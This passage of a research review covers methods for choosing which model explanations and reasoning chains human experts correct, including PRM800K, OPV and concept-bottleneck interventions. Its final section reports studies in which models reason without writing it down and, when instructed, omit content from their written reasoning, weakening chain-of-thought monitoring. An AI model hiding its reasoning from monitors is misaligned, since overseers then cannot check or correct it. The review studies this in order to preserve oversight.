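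With half of each training set corrected, this selection rule raised average accuracy across six benchmarks by 0.8 points over selection by vote entropy, though accuracy was slightly lower on one of them. The form of the correction mattered more, with accuracy about 3 points higher when GPT-3.5 revised the small model's steps than when it wrote its own solution.

### Certain and uncertain explanations

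Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, select items by how certain the explanation is. Their method, XIGL, works with graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected points called nodes. The explanation scores each node by how strongly a small change to it would affect the prediction. XIGL converts these scores into positive shares p that add up to 1, then calculates their entropy:

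−Σ p · log p / log N

N is the number of nodes, and dividing by log N makes graphs of different sizes comparable. With four nodes, equal shares give 1, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12.

Younesian and colleagues tested two opposite rules for using entropy to choose which explanations to review. One selects the least certain explanations, in which importance is spread over many nodes, and the other selects the most certain, in which a few nodes have nearly all of it. The argument for reviewing the most certain explanations is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and a shortcut is often simpler than the real cue. A model that relies on one purple node as a shortcut will give that node nearly all the importance. But a model that correctly relies on one small, distinctive feature will also concentrate importance on a few nodes, so entropy can't distinguish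 the two cases.

The experiments used two datasets with planted shortcuts. The first contains 1,000 artificial graphs, each with one of two small shapes attached. The shape determines the class, but in the training graphs the researchers also added purple nodes to one class and cyan nodes to the other. The second contains handwritten digits converted into graphs of coloured patches, and in the training graphs the colours of some patches reveal the digit. These clues are absent or random in the test graphs, so a model that relies on them does little better than guessing (50% accuracy on the shapes and 10% on the digits).

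The program already had the class of every training graph, so it only looked up stored answers about which nodes the model should rely on. It obtained 110 corrected explanations for the shapes and 510 for the digits. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on the test graphs over five runs for each of four network architectures.

| Data and architecture | Random | Least certain prediction | Least certain explanation | Most certain explanation |
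|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, GCN | 58.1 ± 21.1 | 54.7 ± 10.0 | 59.9 ± 20.4 | 64.0 ± 13.9 |
| Shapes, GIN | 68.8 ± 22.9 | 63.9 ± 12.4 | 66.7 ± 27.1 | 66.9 ± 19.5 |
| Shapes, GraphSAGE | 59.9 ± 16.7 | 73.2 ± 23.7 | 55.2 ± 7.5 | 56.3 ± 11.9 |
| Shapes, GAT | 52.7 ± 14.1 | 60.4 ± 22.1 | 53.9 ± 9.8 | 50.1 ± 1.8 |
| Digits, GCN | 26.5 ± 3.5 | 22.6 ± 6.2 | 28.2 ± 2.1 | 28.8 ± 0.7 |
| Digits, GIN | 32.7 ± 2.8 | 25.5 ± 3.9 | 30.9 ± 2.6 | 27.8 ± 2.8 |
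| Digits, GraphSAGE | 25.9 ± 2.3 | 22.6 ± 8.5 | 26.4 ± 5.3 | 28.3 ± 3.9 |
| Digits, GAT | 26.9 ± 2.3 | 26.6 ± 1.2 | 29.2 ± 11.6 | 28.6 ± 5.9 |

Younesian and colleagues conclude that active selection beats random selection in most settings and that reviewing the most certain explanations is the most consistently successful rule, but their figures don't support either conclusion. Random choice came first in two of the eight rows, those for GIN on both datasets, which is the average expected for each rule if all four were equally good. In pairwise comparisons, the other three rules beat random choice in 11 of 24 cases, including four of eight for reviewing the most certain explanations.

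Most of the differences are also small compared with the spread between runs. For GCN on the shapes, reviewing the most certain explanations beat random choice by 5.9 points, but with five runs per rule the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. Some of the clearest differences are for GIN on the digits, where random choice beat both reviewing uncertain predictions and reviewing certain explanations by roughly three standard errors.

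On the digits, both explanation-based rules beat prediction uncertainty for all four architectures. This fits the idea that reviewing uncertain predictions is a poor way to find shortcuts. But random choice averaged 28.0% across the architectures, against 28.7% and 28.3% for the explanation-based rules, so most of their advantage over prediction uncertainty came from not concentrating on uncertain predictions. On the shapes, prediction uncertainty had the highest average, at 63%, and the other three rules averaged between 58% and 60%.

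When Younesian and colleagues supplied the right explanation for every training graph, average accuracy on the shapes rose from 55% to 73%, although in those runs they planted one coloured node in each graph instead of up to 25. They also noticed that the rule for choosing graphs hardly mattered with a large budget, since a large random sample includes most of the informative graphs.

### Comparing highlights with an expert's outline

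A program can judge whether an explanation points to the right place if an expert has already marked that place. Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, apply this to medical scans on which experts have marked the relevant region, such as a tumour. A technique called Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the areas that most supported the model's prediction. The program measures the mismatch D between the heat map A and the marked region B, and combines it with the entropy H of the prediction:

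D = 1 − 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

score = λ · H + (1 − λ) · D

D is 0 when the two areas coincide and 1 when they don't overlap, and λ sets the weight on uncertainty. If λ is 0.5, a scan with an uncertain prediction (0.88 bits) and a well-placed heat map (D = 0.1) scores 0.49. A scan with a confident prediction (0.08 bits) and a heat map that misses the tumour (D = 0.95) scores 0.52, so the expert reviews it first, although uncertainty sampling would have ranked it near the bottom.

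Uddin and colleagues trained a model on 150 random scans, then added 60 more in each of seven rounds, chosen either at random or by this score. The table gives the percentage of test scans classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Scans | First 150 only | 570, chosen at random | 570, chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 45.1 ± 1.2 | 58.0 ± 3.5 | 77.2 ± 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 45.5 ± 3.5 | 52.4 ± 2.4 |
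| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 30.3 ± 4.1 | 38.3 ± 3.8 | 52.7 ± 2.7 |

These gains are far larger than XIGL's and large compared with the spread between runs. But the results don't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of uncertainty. Uddin and colleagues report that extreme values of λ did worse and conclude that neither criterion is enough alone. But the values they list run from 0.3 to 0.9, which leaves out both mismatch alone (λ = 0) and uncertainty alone (λ = 1). The published figures also compare the method only with random choice. Selection by uncertainty alone might have produced much of the same gain.

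The method also needs a marked region for every scan in the pool before it can select any. Experts had already marked the whole pool, and the budget of 570 scans counts only those whose diagnoses the program looked up. The method could help a hospital with an archive of marked scans decide which ones to have diagnosed, but it would not save radiologists the work of marking them.

Small tumours get high mismatch scores even when the heat map covers them. If a 400-pixel heat map covers all of a 40-pixel tumour, D is 1 − 80/440, or 0.82. The program would treat this scan much like one where the heat map missed the tumour completely, even though a reviewer would find little to correct.

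### Which concept to ask about

An explanation made of named concepts can contain a hundred judgments, and an expert may have time to check only a few. Researchers study this problem with concept bottleneck models, in which the first part predicts concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and the second part uses only those concepts to predict the answer, such as the species. When an expert corrects a concept, the second part recalculates the answer. This fixes that one prediction without changing the model, so the purpose of this work is to catch errors.

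Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared six rules for choosing which concept to correct. The last column of the table shows how many times the second part of the model has to run, where k is the number of concepts.

| Rule | Concept the expert checks first | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 1 |
| Concept uncertainty | The one with a probability closest to 0.5 | 1 |
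| Concept error | The one furthest from its true value | 1 |
| Contribution | The one with most influence on the current answer | 3 |
| Expected change | The one whose true value would change the answer's probabilities most, on average | 2k + 2 |
| Expected certainty | The one whose true value would make the answer most certain, on average | 2k + 2 |

The concept-error rule needs the true values, so it only shows how well a perfect rule might do. To calculate expected change, the program tries both values of each concept, measures how much the answer's probabilities change, and weights the two results by the probability the model assigns to each value.

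On bird photographs with 112 yes-or-no concepts, halving the model's error took 43 corrections per photograph when the program chose concepts at random and 12 when it chose the most uncertain ones. On photographs of skin disease, choosing by expected change worked best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller. Sharing a fixed total of corrections across a batch of photographs also worked better than giving each photograph the same number, because the hard ones could then receive more.

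The extra computing for expected change hardly matters if an expert's time is expensive. Suppose there are 100 concepts and one run of the model's first part takes as long as 100 runs of the second. The rule then adds computing equal to about two runs of the first part per photograph. If an expert's correction costs as much as 1,000 such runs, ten corrections cost as much as 10,000 runs, and the two extra runs are negligible. In Shin and colleagues' calculations, random choice became competitive only when a correction cost about as much as running the model, which they consider unrealistic.

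Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, take account of the fact that some concepts cost more to check than others. Their method, CooP, asks about the concept with the highest score, updates the prediction, and repeats until the budget runs out:

score = α · uncertainty + β · importance − γ · cost

The program sets the three weights by trying different values on separate data. For chest X-rays, the researchers consulted experts and gave concepts a difficulty score of 1 if they were easiest to label, 3 if they were of medium difficulty and 10 if they were hardest. For example, a non-expert can recognise a fracture, while other findings need a radiologist. CooP beat both random choice and a fixed order of questions on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays, and taking labelling difficulty into account improved the results further. The size of the advantage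 is unclear because the paper's abstract reports a gain of 5–10% after five questions, while its results section reports 20–25%.

CooP's published formula can also give a decisive concept too little importance. Suppose the probability of disease is now 0.5, and would be 0.9 if a concept were present and 0.1 if it were absent, with presence and absence equally likely. Checking that concept would nearly settle the diagnosis, but the formula gives it an importance of zero because the average of 0.9 and 0.1 equals the current probability of 0.5. The expected-change rule measures the two changes separately and gives 0.53 bits.

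Both studies used stored concept values as the expert's corrections, which makes the bird results look better than a person could achieve. In one photograph Chauhan and colleagues discuss, CooP requested values for the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The model was uncertain about these concepts because the photograph didn't show them. The stored data contain the answers, but an expert looking at the same photograph might not be able to give them.

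Researchers often enter "no" for a concept that the annotator couldn't see. Shin and colleagues found that, on photographs where the model had every concept right, these corrections raised the error to more than seven times its original level. Leaving the model's own estimate in place when the expert can't tell avoids this problem.

The stored values can also contradict the photograph. Researchers usually give every bird the concept values of most birds of its species, so a black tern with white underparts has "black" as its stored value. An expert who correctly reported white could push the model towards the wrong species. Giving all birds of a species the same values also helps to explain why correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on the birds but only to about 29% on the skin photographs. When Shin and colleagues hid half the concepts from the model in artificial data, about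 13% of its answers were still wrong after they corrected the rest. If every listed concept is correct and the diagnosis is still wrong, an expert can't fix it by correcting concepts.

### Letting the reviewer choose

When a program chooses every question, the reviewer learns about the model only from the cases the program selects. Selecting uncertain cases can make the model look worse than it is. In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) show that it can also make the model look better than it is, which they call narrative bias.

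The example is an artificial dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. A classifier trained on about ten points recognises a few red clusters and confidently labels the others blue. Uncertainty sampling then keeps selecting points at the edges of the clusters already found. The classifier soon does well on these points and its explanations look sound, so the reviewer sees a series of successes while most of the red clusters remain undiscovered.

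The bias matters because people draw general conclusions from individual explanations. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of chest X-rays that carry a hospital's watermark. Someone who says a model relies on the watermark means that it will do so in any image that has one, not just in the images they examined.

Popordanoska and colleagues proposed showing the reviewer a summary of the whole model and letting the reviewer choose the next example. Their prototype divides the data into ten groups. For each group, it shows a typical member, the model's usual prediction and a short description, such as "feature 1 is larger than 10". The reviewer looks for a group where the prediction seems wrong and supplies a counterexample from it.

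In a simulation, this approach beat random choice, uncertainty sampling, and alternating between red and blue examples. By the time the simulated reviewer ran out of errors to correct, the classifier was as good as one trained on all the data. But the simulated reviewer had the great advantage of knowing the right answer for every point. It normally used this knowledge to choose the group with the most errors, then the misclassified point closest to that group's typical member. Popordanoska and colleagues also simulated less careful reviewers, who sometimes chose the wrong group but still picked a misclassified point within it. A real reviewer would have to find the errors from a summary that may describe the model badly, as the researchers acknowledge.

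Reviewing random points would correct the reviewer's impression with less effort. If the classifier had found only three of the 25 red clusters, it would mislabel about 88 of the 1,041 points, and a reviewer who checked 50 at random would find about four of those errors. That would show that something was wrong, but random review would be a slow way to find all 22 missing clusters.

Popordanoska and colleagues suggest alternating between the program's choices and the reviewer's. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to checking explanations of a language model's internal activity. A tool called a sparse autoencoder divides that activity into thousands of features, each meant to represent one concept, and other language models describe what each feature responds to. The system first recommends representative features for an expert to inspect, then features close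 to the boundary between two categories, and finally features on which several classifiers trained on the expert's labels disagree. The expert decides when to move to the next phase, and the classifiers extend the labels to features nobody has inspected.

The experts' labels distinguish two faults that can look alike. A feature may respond to unrelated pieces of text, so no description of it could be right, or it may respond to a clear pattern that the description missed. Rewriting the description helps only in the second case. Kim and colleagues tested DECODE on 16,384 features with three experts, too few to show whether giving experts control over the phases improves the labels.

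### Shortcuts nobody has mentioned to the reviewer

All these methods assume that a reviewer who sees the explanation of a prediction based on a shortcut will recognise the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this assumption using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a shortcut, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had the shortcut in training. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

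Adebayo and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation: highlights, scores for named concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced the prediction. On tagged images, the faulty model's highlights usually fell on the tag, but the sound model's highlights often did too. They measured how closely the highlights matched an ideal explanation that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the dog photographs, the four highlighting methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound one. A reviewer who marked the tag as irrelevant would often have been correcting a fault that the model didn't have.

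Concept scores gave fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers had included these among the concepts to test. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They told some participants, but not others, about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

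| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlights | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people who didn't know what to look for, since none led them to reject the faulty model. But uninformed participants who saw highlights or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one on a five-point scale, while those who saw no explanation rated the two equally. The explanations may have raised some doubt about the faulty model, but not enough for people to reject it. Only participants who knew about the shortcuts and saw concept scores gave it a median rating below the midpoint. Medians on a five-point scale are a coarse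 measure, though, and informed participants who saw no explanation preferred the faulty model.

The result seems to conflict with the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which trust in the classifier dropped sharply after students saw highlights. But snow is easy to recognise, and nearly half of those students, who had all studied machine learning, suspected that the classifier relied on it before they saw the highlights.

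Adebayo and colleagues advise people who use highlights to examine images that contain the suspected shortcut, and to explain the class associated with it. The choice of images matters because an image without the shortcut, such as a tag, can't produce a highlight on it. If 2% of images carry a tag, there is a 36% chance that 50 randomly chosen images will include none. Selecting the explanations with the least uncertainty might find a tag sooner, since the highlights would be concentrated on a small area. The same rule would tend to miss a blurred background, which covers much of the image.

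Later work has answered parts of the criticism. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a shortcut in the same way and found that a set of faithfulness tests could help users pick a highlighting method that reveals it, though users still have to recognise the shortcut in the highlights. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that highlights helped people familiar with machine learning choose between models, but its sample was too small to detect a slight benefit and it didn't test shortcuts. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites the finding by Adebayo and colleagues as part of the case against such explanations.

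Newer tools haven't solved the problem either. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders have shown promise when training data are scarce or corrupted, particularly if the shortcut is simple. But they often fail on data unlike the training data, where models that rely on shortcuts make errors.

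## Annotation projects that chose which reasoning chains experts read

In most experiments on correcting explanations, a program looks up a stored correction. Several larger projects have instead asked people to read language models' reasoning chains and find the mistakes. Most of these chains are solutions to mathematics problems. A program can often check the final answer, but checking the steps requires a person who can follow the argument.

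### Labels for single steps

The largest of these projects collected labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution one score, and learns from whether past solutions reached the right answer. Developers use both kinds to pick the best of another model's solutions, or to reward that model during training.

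*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built such a model. The model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Five steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.90, and lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.18.

Step labels take a lot of work because each solution needs several judgments, whereas outcome labels take almost none when the answer is already known. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution. Labellers read the steps in order, marked each one positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project stopped at the first negative step. They used neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful.

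A step label also contains more information than a label for the whole solution. Suppose 90% of solutions to a hard problem are wrong and the first error is equally likely to be in any of ten steps. Learning whether a solution is right gives 0.47 bits on average, and also learning where the first error is adds about 3 bits.

Lightman and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each question. The process reward model's top-ranked solution was right for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model's and 61.3% for the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. In a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions, step labels still gave better results.

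Outcome labels also reward solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In the smaller experiment, outcome labels from a large process reward model worked better than labels from an answer key. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the large model labels such solutions better.

### Convincing wrong answers

In the first phase of the OpenAI project, labellers compared alternative versions of each step. They spent much of their time on repetitive alternatives and long, uninteresting solutions. This phase produced only about 5% of the labels. The second phase ran for ten rounds, each with a selection step:

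1. A language model writes many solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with the answer key and keeps the solutions that are wrong.
3. The current process reward model scores those solutions, and the ones with the highest scores go to labellers.
4. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.

Lightman and colleagues call the selected items "convincing wrong-answer solutions". Suppose one has five steps, and the reward model gives each a 0.98 probability of being correct. Because the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, so the reward model has rated a wrong step as almost certainly correct. The labeller's job is to find that step. Labelling a wrong solution with a score of 0.01 would improve the reward model less, because the model already rates that solution as very likely wrong.

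This rule can select confident errors only because the answer key identifies wrong answers before anyone reads them. A hospital can't use the rule to catch wrong diagnoses it doesn't yet know about, but it could apply the rule to old cases with confirmed diagnoses to improve its model.

The guarantee also has exceptions, because the program sometimes marked a right answer as wrong and a labeller can overlook the faulty step. OpenAI gave labellers the correct final answer to help them, and admitted only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

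Selecting solutions with wrong answers leaves out those that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Only 13% of the solutions labelled in the second phase reached the correct answer, and they were included because researchers had added them deliberately or the program had misgraded them. The labels therefore can't be used to estimate how often the language model is wrong, or how often it reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning.

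Repeating the project with randomly chosen solutions would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues tested selection in a simulation. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers filled 80% of the training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, and the rest with the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions, right or wrong. The large reward model from the human project then labeled these solutions. The researchers estimated that training on 1,000 selected solutions would work about as well as training on 2,600 random ones.

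That figure comes from a simulation in which a large reward model replaced the human labellers. If the model misses a subtle error in a solution, the simulation labels the faulty step as correct. Selecting convincing solutions makes such misses more likely, so the simulation may understate the gain from careful human labelling. Labellers' own mistakes, which the simulation leaves out, could reduce that gain.

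The selection rule in the simulation also differed from the one in the human project, where Lightman and colleagues retrained the reward model after every round and used its new scores to make the next selection. When they tried this in the simulation, training became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the final models were no better than without retraining. They still expect some form of retraining to help, but say they have no concrete evidence for it.

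Selection was also slightly less effective than expected at the largest budget, which was 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem. Lightman and colleagues suspect that the selected solutions were too similar.

### Summaries and repeated verdicts

Newer reasoning models write much longer chains, with false starts and repeated calculations. An expert who labels every step of such a chain spends a lot of time on steps that don't affect the answer. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each chain as a short solution, usually of about seven steps. Their Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV) checks the short version and reports either the first wrong step or that there is none.

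To choose solutions for experts, the researchers ran the verifier several times on each one and calculated its consistency, the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. Suppose that in 16 runs, six place the first error in step 3, five place it in step 5, and five find no error. The consistency is 6/16, or 0.375. Solutions with low consistency made up 80% of those sent to experts. The other 20% were chosen at random from solutions with high consistency, to catch errors that the verifier missed every time.

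Consistency measures whether the runs agree on where the error is, as well as whether there is one. If all 16 runs find an error but place it in different steps, the score is low. That suits a project meant to teach the verifier to locate errors. A team that only wanted to reject wrong solutions would do better to measure agreement on whether the solution is correct.

Three experts read each selected solution with the help of a reference solution. The researchers kept a label only if all three found the solution correct, or at least two placed the first error within two steps of each other. At three readings each, the 40,000 annotated solutions required at least 120,000 readings. The agreement rule removes doubtful labels, but it also discards some of the experts' work, and experts probably disagree most about the same solutions that confuse the verifier.

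Wu and colleagues tested the verifier on 2,202 of the expert-labelled solutions, which they had kept out of training, and on ProcessBench, an older public set. The table gives the verifier's F1 scores for recognising correct solutions without a reference answer. F1 combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts.

| Verifier | OPV's own test set | ProcessBench |
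|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 75.5 | 91.1 |
| OPV after the first stage | 75.4 | not reported |
| OPV after the second stage | 79.0 | not reported |
| Final OPV | 83.1 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 76.3 | 92.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 94.2 |

On its own test set, OPV, which has 32 billion parameters, did clearly better than the last two models in the table, which are much larger. About half of the solutions in the set are correct, so a verifier that accepted everything would score about 67. A lead of seven or eight points is therefore substantial. The models' scores are much closer on ProcessBench, probably because its errors are easier to find.

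The main results compare OPV with other models and its own earlier versions, but not with a verifier trained on randomly chosen solutions. The versions also learned from different amounts of labelled data, and the final one had additional reinforcement learning. The improvement from 75.5 to 83.1 therefore shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how much choosing uncertain solutions contributed.

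The first stage selected solutions with a consistency below 0.25 and brought no improvement. A consistency that low requires at least five different verdicts on a solution of about seven steps, so the verifier was close to guessing. Some of those solutions may have been too confusing for it to learn much from, like the blurred scans that uncertainty sampling keeps selecting. The second stage raised the limit to 0.5, and the score rose, though the larger amount of data could also explain this.

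Wu and colleagues then used OPV to find solutions with right answers but unsound reasoning. They ran it eight times on each of 674,000 mathematics solutions in a public training set whose final answers had already passed a check. At least six of the eight runs found an error in 53,700 solutions. Experts examined 50 of these and agreed with OPV on 44, which implies that about 7% of the whole set has faulty reasoning.

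That estimate is a minimum, because the experts examined none of the other 620,300 solutions. If 2% of those were also faulty, the total would be nearly 9%. Reviewing a random sample of the solutions that OPV passed would have shown how many errors it missed.

Experts who read a summary are also judging the work of the model that wrote it. Two of the six false alarms came from summaries that left gaps in a sound argument. The opposite mistake, filling a gap in the original reasoning, is harder to notice. DeepSeek-V3 had instructions to write a solution with no logical gaps but to add nothing that the original lacked. If it filled a gap anyway, the experts would have approved an argument that the first model never made.

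### Correcting a step or taking a vote

A verifier trained on expert labels has to improve on running the model several times and taking the most common answer, which needs no expert labels. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a model solved 55.2% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition with a single attempt. An unweighted vote over 64 attempts raised this to 66.6%, and weighting the votes with OPV raised it to 73.3%. More than half of the gain therefore came from voting alone, and OPV added the equivalent of about two of the competition's 30 problems.

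In *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, Cai, Chang and Han (2023) made a similar comparison in which people corrected the reasoning directly. In their Manual Correction System, GPT-3 wrote five chains for each question, and a program ranked the questions by the entropy of the five final answers. For the 40% with the highest entropy, a person read the most probable chain and changed, added or deleted single sentences. GPT-3 then answered again from the corrected chain.

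In one example, GPT-3 had to name the number made of 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones. It set up the addition correctly but gave the total as 303, and the person changed this to 383. In another, it counted Clarence's oranges correctly, then subtracted the Skittles he had bought. The person deleted the sentence with the subtraction.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on seven of the twelve datasets. Voting used the same five chains as the correction system.

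| Dataset | One chain | Vote | Human correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction (AddSub) | 82.8 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| One-equation problems (SingleEq) | 85.0 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 94.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.5 | 58.9 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 72.3 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| Joining last letters of words | 49.2 | 54.4 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
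| Tracking coin flips | 81.4 | 93.2 | 81.4 | 93.2 |

On the eight arithmetic datasets, human correction improved accuracy by an average of 4.7 points over a single chain, and voting improved it by about 3.3. Voting did better than human correction on five of the twelve datasets, including coin flips, where human correction made no difference. Using both gave an average gain of 6.4 points on arithmetic, about three points more than voting alone.

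Voting and correction complement each other because they fix different mistakes. Cai and colleagues found that voting often helped when GPT-3 had misinterpreted the question, since the model might interpret it correctly in other attempts. Voting did little for calculation errors, which a person could fix by changing one line. People could also add a missing unit conversion, but editing a single sentence couldn't fix a chain that used the wrong approach throughout.

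On SingleEq, GPT-3's five answers agreed on 369 of the 508 problems, and the shared answer was wrong on only 8 of them. On the other 139 problems, which had nonzero answer entropy, the first chain's answer was wrong on 68. Reviewers who read those 139 would therefore see 68 of the 76 errors, compared with about 21 if they read 139 problems chosen at random.

After correction, about 38 answers were still wrong. All five chains could have agreed on the wrong answer in at most 8 of these cases, so a person had reviewed at least 30 of them. Better selection could therefore have fixed only a few more errors. The larger problem was that correcting one chain often didn't produce a right answer.

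Cai and colleagues estimate that a person took 60 seconds to solve one of these problems and 30 seconds to check and correct a chain. Correcting 40% of the chains would take an average of 12 seconds of human time per problem. Correction combined with voting gave 94.1% accuracy, slightly better than the 93.2% for people solving every problem themselves. But a vote of ten chains reached 92.5%, the same as human correction without voting, and took no human time. It therefore makes sense to find out how many errors a larger vote would remove before planning a correction project.

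### Two comparisons with random choice

*Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested selection for a slightly different task, in which people wrote their own reasoning chains for four to eight questions. These chains served as examples in the language model's prompt for all other questions. The method, Active-Prompt, chooses the questions by running the model ten times on each of up to 1,000 candidates and picking those on which its answers vary most.

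Across eight datasets, one OpenAI model averaged 81.6% accuracy with examples chosen by answer entropy and 79.4% with random examples. Another model averaged 75.3% and 71.8%, respectively. Choosing questions by the model's own confidence ratings worked poorly because the ratings were often too high.

Who wrote the examples could matter more than which questions were chosen. On the task of joining the last letters of words, selected examples gave 67.7% accuracy in the main test, and random ones gave 65.5%. In a separate comparison of two annotators, one annotator's selected examples gave only 58.3% and the other's 57.5%. On school mathematics, however, both annotators' examples beat the random ones by more than three points.

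*TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of selection on records of actions instead of written reasoning. Its dataset contains 1,918 logs of simulated household tasks in which a program planted a fault. The program might move an object the agent needed, make the agent repeat an action, or lock the fridge partway through. A classifier had to identify where in the system the fault appeared, who or what was responsible, and what kind of fault it was.

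When the program chose the logs with the most uncertain predictions, the classifier reached an average F1 score of 0.65 after 300 labels. With randomly chosen logs, it needed 400. Both methods levelled off at about 0.66, so choosing uncertain logs saved labels but didn't produce a better classifier in the end. The labels came from the program that had planted the faults, so the test doesn't show whether this method saves people's time. It would save none if uncertain logs took a third longer to read than randomly chosen ones.

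Three people also audited some of the logs, starting with the most uncertain ones. They confirmed 98.1% of the labels they saw and rejected none. They had little to correct because the program had recorded which fault it planted. Logs from real agents would have messier faults and no such record, and selecting which logs to review might be more useful or less useful there.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

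Process labels and manual corrections require a model to write its reasoning in enough detail for a person to find the mistake. Tests published in late 2026 suggest that models increasingly reason without writing that much detail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

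凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on these tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models omit things without such an instruction.

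*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), links the change to ordinary progress in training. Models that predict text better after initial training are also better at reasoning without a written chain, and some architecture changes add to this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its chain contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect chains to become harder to monitor as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning.

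Whether a model relied on the steps it wrote matters less for a project like PRM800K than for one meant to find out why a model gave its answer. A false step in a proof is false either way, so labelling it still teaches a verifier to recognise bad arguments. But the labels become less precise if the model writes fewer steps. When a model does most of a calculation internally and writes only the result, a reviewer can mark the result as wrong but can't show where the calculation failed.

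If a model can reach the answer without writing anything, a sound chain is also weaker evidence that the model had sound reasons, because it may have written the chain as a rationalisation.

Reading chains is still useful. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read a model's chain detect misbehaviour better than monitors that see only its actions, and longer chains are usually easier to monitor. Developers may also be able to slow or reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its chain contains information about its output. This training improved monitoring in all three models whose chains the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in models with ordinary chains. But a chain can help predict an answer without giving the full reason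 for it, so chains still need to be tested for faithfulness.

Unwritten reasoning could also affect which chains are worth an expert's time. A program can ask the model each question twice, once with a written chain and once without. If the model can answer only when it writes a chain, it probably relies on that chain, and an expert who reads it has a better chance of finding the real cause of an error. If the model gives the same answer both times, the chain may have been unnecessary, and testing the model on changed inputs may reveal more than reading the chain. By AISI's estimates, earlier models would have needed a written chain to solve a problem that takes a strong student 20 minutes, but GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve it without one.

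## Experiments on how far one correction carries

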